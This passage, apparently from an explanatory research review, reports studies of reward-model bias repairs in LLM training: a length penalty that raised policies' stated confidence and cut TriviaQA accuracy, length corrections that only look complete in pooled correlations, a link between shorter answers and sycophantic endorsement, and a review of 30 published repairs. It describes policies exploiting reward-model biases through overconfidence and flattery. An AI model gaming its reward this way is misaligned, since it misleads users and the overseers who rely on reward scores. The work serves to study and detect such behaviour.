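| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
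| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended factual test | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy gave in to the user, showed no statistically significant change either. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at the original Llama model's levels, so the penalty must have caused the harm. Lamparth and colleagues call this harmful bias substitution, in which optimisation moved from length to confidence. They note that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to penalise.

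The penalty clearly did harm, but the evidence that optimisation moved to another bias is weaker. Accuracy fell by 15 points, while stated confidence rose by only 0.04. Accuracy may have fallen because shorter answers left out useful reasoning, and dropping hedges saves tokens even if the reward model doesn't reward confidence. Researchers could repeat the training with a reward model that doesn't reward confidence. If confidence still rose, the length penalty alone would explain the increase.

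The penalty may also have been too strong to simply remove a bias. Lamparth and colleagues fixed its size in advance instead of estimating how much this reward model relied on length. Before the penalty, the model's scores varied little with length among answers to the same prompt, and it gave lower scores to unusually long arithmetic solutions. A large penalty could therefore have turned a weak preference into a strong bias towards short answers.

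They also tested a published correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve to the relationship between score and length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037 for five reward models. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt. Among those answers, the four newer models ended with negative correlations, three of them farther from zero than before the correction. On arithmetic problems, all five models ended with positive correlations.

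Removing the bias raised the selected answers' length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates for two reward models and lowered them for two others. Arithmetic accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. The overall correlation had made the repair look nearly complete because it mixed differences between prompts with differences between answers.

### Length and sycophancy

Correcting for length could also affect sycophancy if the two vary together. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault, and an LLM judge labelled whether each answer endorsed the poster's behaviour.

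Answers that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). When the researchers asked for a separate yes-or-no verdict, answers were only 15 characters shorter if the verdict favoured the poster, and the interval included zero. The link between endorsement and shorter answers therefore seems to depend on how a model expresses its support in an open-ended answer.

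Telling people they were wrong may take more explanation than reassuring them. If so, penalising length could make reassurance more common. Correcting for sycophancy could also lengthen answers, which a developer might mistake for a new verbosity problem.

However, these correlations are in policies' answers and don't measure what a reward model rewards. The length-penalty experiment found no significant change in sycophancy, but it measured sycophancy as giving in to the user, whereas the Reddit comparison measured endorsement of bad behaviour. An experiment that penalised length and then measured endorsement would test the link directly.

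### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in reward models or in preference training. None reported enough evidence to confirm a successful repair. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. Twelve reported better answers from the resulting policies but did not measure enough other surface features to rule out the substitution of one bias for another. The remaining 13 did not measure the policies' quality. None of the 30 measured whether the policies became more confident.

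Many of the repairs may work, but the measurements needed to show it are missing. A repair could also improve answers substantially and still fail this demanding standard because nobody had checked the answers' confidence. But the results for retraining on counterfactual pairs and for HARVE have the same limitation, because they come from fixed pairs of answers.

### Evidence that partial repairs help

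The probe method in *One Bias After Another* has been tested more directly. The researchers built new length directions from 293 AlpacaEval prompts, then used the repaired reward models to select the best of 64 answers to each of 512 other prompts. The average absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Length-adjusted win rates improved for four of the five reward models, and the method did better than the correction by Huang and colleagues.

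On arithmetic, the same correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The gains are small, but they are in the quality of selected answers, which tests on fixed pairs can't measure.

These results are reasonable evidence against the claim that repairing one bias is futile. A developer who wants better answers should welcome an improvement even if it comes with another change, provided that change isn't dangerous. Lamparth and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *One Bias After Another*, agree that the method improved quality for four of the five reward models. They count it among the five repairs with a harmful result because of the fifth model.

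The reply doesn't show what would happen in reinforcement learning, which can move a policy much further than best-of-64 selection. The win rates were also adjusted for length but not for confidence or flattery, so either could have increased without being detected.

### Testing a repair

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair on optimised answers from at least two starting policies from different model families. The answers can come from best-of-N selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, and developers should measure at least their length, confidence, sycophancy and true quality. Developers should also report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the repair, and estimate the correction from differences between answers to the same prompt.

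Lamparth and colleagues also suggest setting a tolerance for each measure based on its margin of error, because a feature's average will almost never stay exactly the same. Checking many features makes it more likely that one will exceed its tolerance by chance. The researchers accept these false alarms to miss fewer real substitutions.

If a repair passes, that shows only that optimisation did not replace the removed bias with another in the measured panel. It may still exploit a feature nobody measured. Averages can also hide opposite changes. If a policy became more flattering to half its users and colder to the rest, its average flattery might not change, so a developer should also check the distribution of measurements across prompts.
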